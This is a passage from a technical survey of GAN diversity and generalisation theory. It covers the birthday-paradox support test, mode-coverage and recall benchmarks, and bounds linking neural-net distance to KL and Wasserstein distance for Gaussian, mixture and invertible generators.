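Corollary 3.2 shows that a discriminator of limited size cannot rule out a generator with a small support, but it does not show whether training ever produces one. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tried to measure the support of GANs then in use. Earlier tests usually looked for memorised training images instead.

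### The birthday paradox test

No one can look through hundreds of thousands of generated images and count the distinct ones, but a much smaller sample contains information about the total. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over one half, although there are 365 possible days. In general, $M$ draws contain about $M^2/2$ pairs. If the distribution is uniform over $N$ items, each pair matches with probability $1/N$, so the probability of at least one match is about

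$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{M^2}{2N}\right).$$

The probability of a duplicate reaches one half at $M\approx1.18\sqrt N$. Arora and Zhang use a rounded version, in which the support size is probably about $s^2$ if samples of size $s$ often contain a duplicate.

A GAN almost never produces exactly the same image twice, because its input noise is continuous, so the test looks for near-duplicates. The researcher draws $s$ images from the generator, uses an automatic similarity measure to flag the 20 closest pairs, and checks those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. Repeating this with new batches shows how often a batch of that size contains any. A crude similarity measure can miss some near-duplicates but cannot add false ones, because a person confirms each pair. Arora and Zhang therefore treated their estimates as upper bounds on the support size.

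They also gave a bound for non-uniform distributions. If some set of $N$ images has total probability $\rho$ under the generator, then $M$ samples contain a duplicate with probability at least about $1-\exp(-M^2\rho^2/2N)$. The paper has $\rho$ instead of $\rho^2$, but the square is needed because both images in a matching pair must come from the set. The difference is negligible when $\rho$ is close to 1.

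### Results on faces and small photographs

The first data set was CelebA, which contains photographs of about 11,000 celebrities. The faces are centred and aligned, so the distance between pixel values measured similarity well enough. Arora and Zhang tested a DCGAN and a MIX+DCGAN, which combines three generators as in the 2017 theorem on mixtures. For both, a batch of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time, and a batch of 640 did so 90% of the time. The rule gives a support of about 160,000 images, fewer than the 200,000 in the training set. The third model, ALI (adversarially learned inference), adds a network that maps images back to noise. It needed a batch of about 1,000 images for a 50% chance of a duplicate, which implies a support of about a million. To make the comparison fair, Arora and Zhang gave it a discriminator about the same size as the DCGAN's.

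The estimates for faces rose in the ICLR 2018 version, *Do GANs learn the distribution?* by Arora, Risteski and Zhang. According to Padala and Gujar, its batch sizes were 800 for DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN and 1,200 for ALI. That puts the DCGAN's support at about 640,000 (800 squared), three times the size of the training set, whereas the earlier estimate was slightly below it. Webster (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, called the test crude and concluded from it that the support could be quite large relative to the training set. Arora and Zhang pointed out that most of us know several thousand people and that the only doubles among them are twins, so under either set of figures the GANs produced far less variety than real faces have.

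The second data set was CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. Pixel distance was uninformative, so they compared images by the top-layer features of a trained classifier. The DCGAN's closest pairs were mostly blurry blobs, so they switched to a Stacked GAN, then the best generator for this data set, and tested each class separately.

| Class | Batch size at which duplicates become likely | Implied support |
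|---|---|---|
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 2,500 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 40,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 90,000 |
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 |

Only the figures for automobiles and frogs are below 6,000, the number of real images per class. The generator tended to repeat one automobile image, which partly explains the low figure for that class.

For both data sets, Arora and Zhang searched the training set for the images nearest to each duplicate and found that these looked quite different from it. The GANs therefore lacked variety but had not memorised training images, as far as the similarity measures could detect copies. Corollary 3.2 allows for this outcome.

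The test failed on two other kinds of model. For a DCGAN trained on three million bedroom photographs, the closest pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. The closest clean pairs did not look alike, so the test gave no estimate. A variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model with no discriminator, produced faces too blurry to judge. The 2017 experiments therefore do not show whether GANs were less diverse than the alternatives of the time.

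### Diversity and the size of the discriminator

If the discriminator's size limits diversity, a larger discriminator should give a more varied generator. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs on faces with discriminators of eight widths, from 16 to 128 in steps of 16, and kept the other settings fixed. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so the largest discriminator had about 64 times as many as the smallest. The estimated support size grew almost linearly with the number of weights and then levelled off. They suggested that adding useful capacity beyond that point might also require changing the depth.

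The near-linear growth matches the form of Corollary 3.2, but the support of 1.6 billion images calculated earlier for a million weights is ten thousand times the 160,000 found for the DCGAN. The corollary therefore doesn't establish that a generator with 160,000 images can escape detection. A fully trained discriminator might have detected the missing variety, in which case the low diversity came from the training process, not the discriminator's size. A wider discriminator also changes the gradients the generator receives throughout training, so it could increase diversity for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Arora and Zhang called the experiment a crude first test and asked for more extensive ones.

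### How much a duplicate proves

A small support leads to frequent duplicates, but the test relies on the reverse inference, from frequent duplicates to a small support, which is less reliable. If half of all batches of 400 images contain a duplicate, then two random images match with probability at least about 1 in 115,000. If the generator is uniform, its support is about 115,000 images. But a generator that produces one particular face 0.42% of the time and never repeats any other would also produce a duplicate in half of all batches of 400, even though its support is unlimited.

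Arora and Zhang recognised this problem and answered that such an imbalance would be a failure of training. This is fair, but they also claim, in a second theorem, that a set of roughly $s^2$ images must carry nearly all of the probability, and the generator with one common face is a counterexample. Their figure of 90% at 640 images is some evidence against such an extreme case, because a uniform distribution would give about 83% and the generator with one common face about 75%. However, the reported figures are too rough to be conclusive.

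Aiylam, Alam and Wang (2018) noted in *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that it is also unclear what counts as a duplicate. *GAIT* (2019) describes a version of the test that replaces the human judge with a rule: two images are duplicates if they lie within a fixed distance of each other. The researchers set this distance so that a sample of real MNIST digits would have an estimated support of about ten, one for each digit. A stricter threshold would have given a much larger estimate for the same images.

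Arora and Zhang did not run the test on real photographs in their 2017 paper, a control that would show how often it reports duplicates in data that has none. CelebA has about 11,000 people, so a random batch of 400 of its photographs contains around seven pairs that show the same person. The GAN results are harder to interpret without knowing whether an inspector would call any of those pairs duplicates.

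Comparisons between papers are also difficult. Izutov (2018), in *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs*, used a face-recognition network to measure similarity and found duplicates in batches of 250, which implies a support of about 60,000. That is three times the size of the training set of 20,000 images, and Izutov compared this ratio with 0.8 for the DCGAN. But the DCGAN's support was more than twice as large in absolute terms.

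Experiments that do not count duplicates also found low diversity. Santurkar, Schmidt and Mądry (2017), as summarised by Aiylam and colleagues, trained classifiers on real photographs labelled with attributes, such as whether a face is smiling, and applied them to generated images. The categories were close to balanced for some GANs, including ALI, and very uneven for many others. In another experiment, hundreds of thousands of generated images were only about as useful for training a classifier as a few hundred real ones. A loose definition of a duplicate can't easily explain this second result.

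### Adding an encoder does not remove the problem

ALI and the closely related BiGAN were possible remedies because their discriminators receive more information. These models train an encoder $E$, which maps an image $x$ to a code $E(x)$, alongside the generator. The discriminator has to distinguish pairs $(x,E(x))$, where $x$ is a real image, from pairs $(G(z),z)$, where $z$ is noise. To fool it, the encoder should learn to reverse the generator, which ought to discourage the generator from mapping many values of $z$ to one image.

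The proof of Corollary 3.2 does not cover this case because it does not provide an encoder. Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, found an encoder that makes the proof work. They assume that the images contain a little noise, for instance Gaussian noise in place of every hundredth pixel, which a viewer would hardly notice. The encoder returns those pixels as the code. The generator stores $m$ images, uses $z$ to select one of them, and writes $z$ into that image's noise pixels.

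In both kinds of pair, the code then equals the noise pixels of the image. The only remaining difference is that real images come from the full distribution and generated ones from a list of $m$. If the stored images are random draws from the real distribution, the two kinds of pair give any fixed discriminator the same average payoff. A covering argument like the one in Theorem 3.1 extends this to all discriminators with $p$ weights at once, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, when

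$$m=\frac{p\,\Delta^2\log^2(p\,\Delta L L_\phi/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is the support size from Corollary 3.2 times a logarithmic factor. Apart from the noise pixels, the generator has only $m$ outputs, and the codes contain no information about what the images show. The training objective therefore cannot guarantee variety or meaningful codes. The theorem does not show that ALI training finds this solution, and ALI had the highest diversity in the birthday test.

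### Mode counts from 2017 to 2025

Later researchers mostly used automatic measures. One common benchmark is StackedMNIST, which combines three random handwritten digits into one image, giving 1,000 equally likely combinations. Researchers use a trained classifier to identify the digits in generated images, then count how many combinations appear. The KL divergence between the combinations' frequencies and the uniform distribution measures how evenly they appear.

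Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, used this benchmark to test R3GAN, a simplified modern GAN. Its discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, and two penalties keep the discriminator's gradients small, one on real images and the other on generated ones. With a small network and both penalties, the original GAN loss produced 693 combinations with a KL of 0.927, while the relative loss produced all 1,000 with a KL of 0.078. A generator spread evenly over 693 combinations would have a KL of only 0.367, so uneven frequencies account for most of the first figure. The full R3GAN did better still:

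| Model | Combinations out of 1,000 | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| WGAN-GP (Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty) | 959 | 0.73 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial score matching | 1,000 | 1.49 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 |

This is a large improvement on the GANs of 2017, but not all of it comes from better losses. *AdaGAN* (2017) found that simple GANs could already produce all 1,000 combinations, and could not reproduce earlier reports of missing ones. *$(\alpha_D,\alpha_G)$-GANs* (2023) averaged results over 100 training runs per setting and found that the original GAN's coverage fell as the learning rate or training time increased. The count reported for a model can therefore depend heavily on its settings.

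A generator could also get a perfect score on StackedMNIST with very little variety. If it stored one picture for each combination, it would produce all 1,000 with a KL of zero. The KL between the frequencies of the combinations is never larger than the KL between the distributions of images, so a value of 0.029 sets no upper limit on the KL between the distributions of images.

A count of the clusters found can even hide errors in their proportions. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) reports a test on a grid of 25 Gaussian clusters, where a cluster counts as found if at least one generated point lands near its centre. WGAN-GP and the proposed BOLT-GAN found all 25, while a standard GAN found between 5 and 8. On a second measure, which compares the probability in each cell of a fine grid, the standard GAN had a slightly lower error than the other two (0.91 against 0.96).

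### Recall and memorisation in recent models

Recall measures diversity in images without labelled modes. A trained network turns each image into a list of features, treated as a point in space. One draws a ball around each generated point, reaching its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. Huang and colleagues reported a recall of 0.49 for R3GAN on a set of face photographs, against 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN reached 0.59, against 0.48 for the older BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. On these figures, modern GANs have closed most of the gap in diversity with diffusion models.

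Recall can be misleading too. In another test with 25 clusters, *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) reports a recall of 0.947 for a standard GAN but a coverage of only 0.218. Coverage is sensitive to how evenly the generator spreads over the clusters. The proposed method, which discourages the generator from mapping many noise inputs to similar outputs, raised coverage to 0.432 and barely changed recall. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of measures for generated medical scans, tested recall and coverage by deleting up to 80% of the generated images. Recall can rise as images are deleted because the balls around the remaining ones get larger. Coverage uses balls around real images instead, and it fell as expected at all 12 layers of the network that supplied the features.

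Some GANs still show the 2017 pattern of low variety without copying. *Scaling Federated Learning Solutions with Kubernetes for Synthesizing Histopathology Images* (2025) describes a GAN for tissue images that showed no sign of memorisation, but its outputs were much less diverse than the training set. This judgement is based largely on looking at samples. Diffusion models appear more prone to copying. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites experiments in which they exposed more of their training data than GANs did, so a model with higher recall is not necessarily safer to train on private images.

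## Discriminators strong enough to bound KL and Wasserstein distance, 2017 to 2018

Arora and colleagues showed that if the discriminators are all 1-Lipschitz functions, the training loss overfits, because two sets of samples from the same high-dimensional Gaussian are far apart in Wasserstein distance. They also showed that if the discriminators have a fixed size, the loss generalises, but a generator with a limited number of distinct outputs can bring it close to its minimum. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, 2017) and Bai, Ma and Risteski (*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, 2018) looked for classes of discriminators small enough for the loss to generalise, yet strong enough that a small neural-net distance puts $Q$ close to $P$ by a standard measure.

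### When a distance of zero means equal distributions

The neural-net distance $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$ compares the averages of discriminators under $P$ and $Q$. If every discriminator has the same average under both, so does every weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant. These sums form the linear span of the class. The span is dense in the bounded continuous functions if, for each such function and any chosen tolerance, it contains a sum within that tolerance at every point. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the span is dense, then $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=0$ only when $P=Q$. On a compact set, such as images with bounded pixel values, density is also necessary.

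This is a weak requirement, because the span can be much richer than the class. For example, weighted sums of single-neuron discriminators $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ give every network with one hidden layer, of any width, and these networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set unless $\sigma$ is a polynomial. With the ReLU activation, $\sigma(u)=\max(u,0)$, this holds even if the weights are bounded, because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive constant only multiplies its output by that constant, which the coefficients of the sum can offset. Sigmoid and tanh neurons do not have this scaling property.

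In the earlier example, a logistic discriminator could not tell data at $-1$ and $+1$ from a generator that always outputs 0. The neuron $\max(x,0)$ can, because its mean is 1/2 on the data and 0 on the generated samples. No other ReLU neuron with a weight vector $(w,b)$ of length 1 gives a larger difference, so the neural-net distance is 1/2. The logistic discriminator failed because its output before the final activation was always linear in $x$, and for the logarithmic loss the condition applies to that output.

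This is consistent with Corollary 3.2. The distance between $P$ and a large sample from it is positive, as the theorem requires, but may still be too small for training to detect.

### Why a small distance guarantees little

In practice the distance never reaches zero, so we need to know what a small value implies. Zhang and colleagues showed that, under the same density condition, if a sequence of learned distributions $Q_n$ satisfies $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q_n)\to0$, then $Q_n$ converges weakly to $P$, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function under $Q_n$ converges to its average under $P$. The converse also holds if one constant bounds the size and slope of all the discriminators. On a compact set, the Wasserstein distance converges to zero exactly when $Q_n$ converges weakly to $P$. However, two distances that agree on which sequences converge can still differ by an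 arbitrarily large factor, depending on the pair of distributions.

A one-dimensional example shows that neural-net distance can be much smaller than Wasserstein distance or KL divergence. Let $Q$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let $P$ have density $1+\cos(2\pi kx)$, which ripples $k$ times across the interval. The Wasserstein-1 distance is $1/(\pi^2k)$. The mean output of a ReLU neuron differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most about $1/(2\pi^2k^2)$, because the ripples nearly cancel in the average. At $k=10$, the two distances are about 0.01 and 0.0005. Both go to zero as $k$ grows, but the Wasserstein distance shrinks only as the square root of the neural-net distance. The KL divergences in the two directions do not shrink, and they sum to 1 for every $k$.

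Zhang and colleagues derived a general bound by counting how much weight it takes to build a function out of discriminators. Suppose a function $g$ is a sum of discriminators whose coefficients have total absolute value $r$. Its mean then differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most $r\,d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$. If $g$ is not in the span, one can approximate it to within $\epsilon(r)$ using total weight $r$, and then

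$$\big|\mathbb E_P[g]-\mathbb E_Q[g]\big|\ \le\ 2\epsilon(r)+r\,d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q).$$

A larger $r$ makes the first term smaller and the second larger. In high dimension, approximating a general Lipschitz function takes an enormous total weight. For a single ReLU neuron and data in the unit ball of $d$ dimensions, the best choice of $r$ gives

$$d_{\mathrm{BL}}(P,Q)=\tilde O\!\left(d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)^{2/(d+3)}\right),$$

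where $d_{\mathrm{BL}}$ is the IPM over functions that are both 1-Lipschitz and bounded by 1, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. For $d=1$ the exponent is 1/2, as in the ripple example. For $d=3{,}072$, the dimension of a small colour image, it is about 0.00065. Ignoring constants, a guarantee of $d_{\mathrm{BL}}\le0.1$ would then require a neural-net distance of about $10^{-1537}$. Adding neurons to the discriminator lowers the weight needed to build each function and so strengthens the distance, which is why larger discriminators help even though one neuron is enough to identify $P$ in principle.

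### Sampling error, whatever the generator's size

The other half of the trade-off is the error from training on $m$ samples. Zhang and colleagues bounded it by the Rademacher complexity of the discriminator class,

$$R_m(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i f(x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are samples from $P$ and the $s_i$ are independent random signs, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If a class can follow random signs closely, it also contains functions whose averages on a sample differ by chance from their averages on $P$.

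Suppose that all discriminator outputs lie in $[-\Delta,\Delta]$, that the class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, and that training finds a $Q$ whose neural-net distance to the training sample is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest that the generator class $\mathcal G$ allows. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\ \le\ \inf_{Q'\in\mathcal G}d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q')+4R_m(\mathcal F)+2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\eta)}{m}}+\varepsilon.$$

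The first term is the error of the best available generator, the next two come from sampling, and the last comes from imperfect training. The size of the generator network does not affect the sampling terms, because these depend only on how far a discriminator's average output on the training data can be from its true value. But the discriminators also define the distance on the left-hand side, so weaker discriminators give a better guarantee partly because that distance misses more differences between distributions.

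For a single ReLU neuron and data in the unit ball, the sampling terms add up to $(4\sqrt2+4\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)})/\sqrt m$. At 99% confidence, about 20,000 samples reduce this to 0.1 in any dimension $d$. After conversion to $d_{\mathrm{BL}}$, the error is of order $m^{-1/(d+3)}$, which shrinks too slowly to be useful for images. Minimising $d_{\mathrm{BL}}$ directly would give a similar rate, $m^{-1/d}$, so the slowness comes mostly from the stronger distance and not from the GAN.

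For networks with many weights, the simplest version of the bound grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is worse than the square-root growth in Arora and colleagues' theorem. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave another version that uses norms of the weight matrices instead of the number of weights. They suggested that this version may explain the success of spectral normalisation, a technique that limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

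Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, asked whether any method of estimating the neural-net distance could beat the obvious one, which is to compute it on the samples. Let the data lie within distance $\Gamma$ of the origin, let the discriminator be a ReLU network with $\ell$ layers, and let $M_i$ limit the Frobenius norm of layer $i$ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). With $m$ samples from each distribution, they proved that for every estimator there is some pair of distributions on which the error is at least

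$$0.17\,\Gamma\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}M_i\cdot m^{-1/2}$$

with probability at least 1/4. The obvious estimator's error is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ell}\;\Gamma\prod M_i\cdot m^{-1/2}$. The two bounds agree on the sample size and on the weight norms, and differ by a factor of $\sqrt\ell$ and by constants. A known bound on Rademacher complexity removes the $\sqrt\ell$, but its error shrinks only as $m^{-1/4}$. Ji and Liang also covered sub-Gaussian data, which may be unbounded but has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

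For example, with five layers, $\Gamma=\prod M_i=1$ and 200,000 samples from each distribution, the upper bound at 99% confidence is about 0.046, and the lower bound is about 0.0004. This is far better than a bound based on the number of weights, but a product of 1 is a strong assumption. A 100 by 100 orthogonal matrix never lengthens its input, yet its Frobenius norm is 10. Four such layers followed by an output vector of length 1 have a product of 10,000, which raises the upper bound to about 460 even though the network's outputs never exceed 1. The result does show that the GAN loss on samples is close to the best possible estimate of the neural-net distance. Any failure to learn $P$ must therefore have another cause, such as the choice of discriminators or the training.

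### The log-density ratio as a discriminator

Weak convergence says little about KL, as the ripple example shows. Zhang and colleagues found a condition that does control it, and the proof takes one line. If $P$ and $Q$ both have positive densities, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_P\!\left[\log\frac pq\right]+\mathbb E_Q\!\left[\log\frac qp\right]=\mathbb E_P\!\left[\log\frac pq\right]-\mathbb E_Q\!\left[\log\frac pq\right].$$

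The right-hand side is the difference in mean of one function, the log-density ratio $\log(p/q)$. If that function belongs to the discriminator class, the difference cannot exceed the largest difference over the class, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q).$$

If the ratio is instead a weighted sum of discriminators with total weight $\Lambda$, the bound is $\Lambda\,d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$. The inequality also bounds the JS divergence, which is at most a quarter of the left-hand side.

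To check this, let $P=N(0,1)$ and $Q=N(\delta,1)$, with $\delta>0$. The log-density ratio is $-\delta x+\delta^2/2$. Its mean is $\delta^2/2$ under $P$ and $-\delta^2/2$ under $Q$, a difference of $\delta^2$. Each KL divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so their sum is also $\delta^2$. Now let the discriminators be linear functions with slope between $-1$ and $1$. The neural-net distance is then $\delta$, the difference between the means of $P$ and $Q$. The log-density ratio is $\delta$ times the discriminator $-x$, plus a constant, so $\Lambda=\delta$ and the bound is also exactly $\delta^2$.

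This condition is much harder to meet than density of the span. In the ripple example the log-density ratio is $\log(1+\cos(2\pi kx))$, which goes to minus infinity wherever the density of $P$ is zero, so no finite sum of bounded discriminators equals it. If $Q$ is the empirical distribution, it has no density and the KL divergence is infinite. A larger generator class can come closer to $P$, but the discriminators must then represent more log-density ratios, and a larger discriminator class has a larger sampling error.

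Zhang and colleagues used this to explain experiments from 2017 in which the likelihood of test images fell while the GAN loss improved. They illustrated the point on two small two-dimensional problems, with 100,000 training samples each. On a single Gaussian, they compared a discriminator of 500 ReLU neurons with the class of quadratic polynomials, which contains the log-density ratio of any two Gaussians. In both cases the loss went to zero and the test likelihood rose steadily, but the likelihood ended higher with the quadratic discriminator.

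On the other problem, sample quality and likelihood did not reliably go together. The data came from a mixture of eight very narrow Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.014, and the generator also had eight Gaussian components. When trained against a discriminator with four hidden layers, the generator produced samples that looked almost the same as real ones, but its test log-likelihood oscillated wildly and was minus infinity more than half of the time late in training. Training by maximum likelihood gave a higher log-likelihood, about 2.7 against 2.0, but got stuck and failed to recover all eight components.

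### Matching the discriminators to the generators

Bai and colleagues started by observing that a discriminator only needs to be strong against distributions the generators can produce. The counterexample in Corollary 3.2 is a distribution on a finite list of points. If the generator class contains only Gaussians, for example, no generator can produce that distribution, so the discriminators do not have to detect it.

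They say that a discriminator class $\mathcal F$ has restricted approximability with respect to a generator class $\mathcal G$ if, for every $P$ and $Q$ in $\mathcal G$,

$$\gamma_L\big(W_1(P,Q)\big)\ \lesssim\ d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\ \lesssim\ \gamma_U\big(W_1(P,Q)\big),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_U$ are increasing functions that are zero at zero, and $\lesssim$ hides constants. In most of their results $\gamma_U(t)=t$ and $\gamma_L(t)$ is between $t$ and $t^2$. The left inequality rules out mode collapse, because a small neural-net distance forces a small Wasserstein distance. The right one ensures that a large neural-net distance is a genuine sign of failure. If the class also has small Rademacher complexity, one can estimate the neural-net distance from a reasonable number of samples. Together these would resolve the dilemma for that generator class.

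**Gaussians.** Let $\mathcal G$ contain Gaussians in $d$ dimensions whose means have length at most $D$ and whose standard deviations in every direction lie between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. Single ReLU neurons are then enough, with

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\,W_1(P,Q)\ \lesssim\ d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\ \le\ W_1(P,Q)$$

and a Rademacher complexity of order $(D+\sigma_{\max}\sqrt d)/\sqrt m$. The proof treats means and variances separately. A linear function is the difference of two ReLU neurons, so at least one of the two shows half of any difference in means. For variances, the mean of $\max(x,0)$ under $N(0,s^2)$ is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so a neuron with a suitable threshold responds to a difference in spread.

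A neuron depends on $x$ only along one direction, which is where the factor $1/\sqrt d$ comes from. For example, $N(0,1.1^2I)$ is 10% more spread out than $N(0,I)$ in every coordinate. In 3,072 dimensions, these small differences add up to a Wasserstein distance of about 5.5, but the average output of the best single neuron differs by only 0.04. By the complexity bound, detecting that difference takes on the order of two million samples. This is a lot for such a simple problem, but far fewer than estimating the Wasserstein distance itself would take, since that number grows exponentially with dimension.

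**Exponential families.** These are distributions with density proportional to $\exp(\langle\theta,T(x)\rangle)$, where $T$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ a list of parameters. The discriminators are linear functions of $T$ with coefficient vectors of length at most 1. Let $Z(\theta)$ be the constant that normalises the density. The mean of $T$ is the gradient of $\log Z$, so $d_{\mathcal F}$ is simply the distance between two gradients. If the curvature of $\log Z$ lies between $a$ and $b$ in every direction, then

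$$a\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}\ \le\ d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\ \le\ b\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

The printed theorem omits the factor $\sqrt2$, but its proof yields it. The unit-variance Gaussians above confirm the factor, because there $a=b=1$ and both sides equal $\delta$, as does the neural-net distance. If the data are also bounded, a similar lower bound holds with the Wasserstein distance in place of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

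**Mixtures of Gaussians.** This case is the closest to mode collapse. Let $\mathcal G$ contain mixtures of $k$ Gaussians with identity covariance, centres within $D$ of the origin, and weights no smaller than some positive minimum. The discriminators are differences of two networks with one hidden layer, each of which can compute the log density of a mixture. Bai and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{W_1(P,Q)^2}{D^2+1}\ \le\ d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\ \le\ 2D\,W_1(P,Q),$$

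with a sampling error that grows only as the square root of $kd$, up to logarithms and terms in $D$ and the minimum weight.

Suppose that a component 10 standard deviations from the others holds 10% of the data, that the generator gives it a weight of only one in a million, and that everything else matches. The Wasserstein distance is about 1, so with $D=10$ the inequality guarantees a neural-net distance of at least 0.01. The KL argument gives a much larger lower bound of about 1.16, the sum of the two KL divergences, because the discriminator class contains the log-density ratio. A fully trained discriminator of this kind will therefore detect a dropped mode.

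### Invertible generators

For neural-network generators, the same idea requires a network that computes the log-density ratio. Bai and colleagues constructed such a network for invertible generators. The generator $G$ has $\ell$ layers with square, invertible weight matrices and a smooth, strictly increasing activation, such as a smoothed leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs). The weight matrices and their inverses have bounded norms. The noise $z$ is Gaussian and has the same dimension as the data.

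The density of $x=G(z)$ follows from the change-of-variables formula,

$$\log p(x)=\log\varphi\big(G^{-1}(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial G^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the noise. The inverse of the generator is itself a network with $\ell$ layers. The first term squares that network's outputs and adds them up, which takes one more layer. The second term looks harder, because a determinant is expensive to compute, but the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation slopes. The determinants of the weight matrices do not depend on $x$, so a single constant in the output layer accounts for them. The slopes contribute a sum of logarithms, which the network can read off its hidden layers.

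A network with at most $\ell+1$ layers and on the order of $\ell d^2$ weights therefore computes $\log p$ exactly. The discriminators are differences of two such networks, with the subtraction counted as a further layer, so the class contains $\log(p/q)$ for every pair in $\mathcal G$. Writing $\tau$ for the smallest standard deviation of any noise coordinate, with $\tau\le1$, the theorem is

$$W_1(P,Q)^2\ \lesssim\ \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\ \le\ d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\ \lesssim\ \frac{\sqrt d}{\tau^2}\Big(W_1(P,Q)+d\,e^{-10d}\Big).$$

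The middle inequality is the KL bound above. The left inequality uses a classical result about transport. If every 1-Lipschitz function of a sample from $P$ has Gaussian-like tails, then $W_1(P,Q)^2$ is at most a constant times $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. Outputs of a network with bounded weights and Gaussian noise have this property. The right inequality holds because the log densities are not too steep wherever $P$ and $Q$ have nearly all their mass.

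If a well-trained discriminator measures a distance of $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ on the samples, the Wasserstein distance to $P$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}=\sqrt{d^4\log m/(\tau^4m)}$. The generators covered by this bound can have exponentially many modes, and the bound implies that a generator with a small loss reproduces most of them. Such a generator learns the distribution in both KL and Wasserstein distance from a number of samples polynomial in the dimension.

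The polynomial grows quickly with dimension, though. With the hidden constants and $\tau$ set to 1, reaching an $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ of 0.1 takes about 17 million samples in 10 dimensions and about $4\times10^{17}$ in 3,072. The constant on the left-hand side can also be large, because it depends on how much the generator can stretch distances. A generator with ten layers that can each double a length can stretch distances by a factor of 1,024, and a neural-net distance of 0.01 then guarantees only that the Wasserstein distance is at most about 100.

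### Generators with low-dimensional output

An invertible generator fills the whole space, but images probably lie near a much lower-dimensional surface. The bounds above break down as $\tau$ goes to zero and some noise coordinates have almost no effect. Bai and colleagues therefore also studied injective generators, whose noise has fewer dimensions than the data and which never map two noise inputs to the same output. As with the shifted segments, the KL divergence is then infinite unless the surfaces for $P$ and $Q$ coincide, so only a distance such as Wasserstein is informative.

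Their solution is to blur both distributions. Let $P^\beta$ be the distribution of a sample from $P$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\beta$. For the two parallel segments at distance $\theta$, whose KL divergence is infinite, each KL divergence after blurring is only $\theta^2/(2\beta^2)$. A small blur makes the distributions easy to tell apart but the log densities very steep, and a large blur hides real differences. The smoothed distance optimises over this choice:

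$$\tilde d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\inf_{\beta\ge0}\Big(d_{\mathcal F}(P^\beta,Q^\beta)+\beta\log\tfrac1\beta\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The discriminators must now approximate $\log p^\beta(x)$, which has no exact formula because it is an integral over all noise inputs that could have led to $x$. The construction runs the generator approximately backwards to find the most likely input, computes the slope and curvature of the integrand there, and replaces the integral by that of a matching Gaussian, a technique known as Laplace's method. A network of size polynomial in $d$ and $1/\beta$ can carry out all these steps. Under smoothness conditions on the generator, the result is

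$$W_1(P,Q)\ \lesssim\ \tilde d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\ \lesssim\ \mathrm{poly}(d)\,W_1(P,Q)^{1/6}+e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

again with a sampling error that is polynomial in $d$. The left inequality is the valuable one, since a small smoothed distance implies a small Wasserstein distance. The right one is weak. A generator within $10^{-6}$ of the data in Wasserstein distance could still have a smoothed distance of 0.1 times a polynomial in $d$, so a poor score does not prove that the generator is poor.

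Adding noise works here because an injective generator spreads its output over a continuous surface and cannot collapse onto a few points. Noise did not make JS divergence useful in Arora and colleagues' Gaussian example, where the two distributions were finite sets of points.

### Experiments on synthetic data

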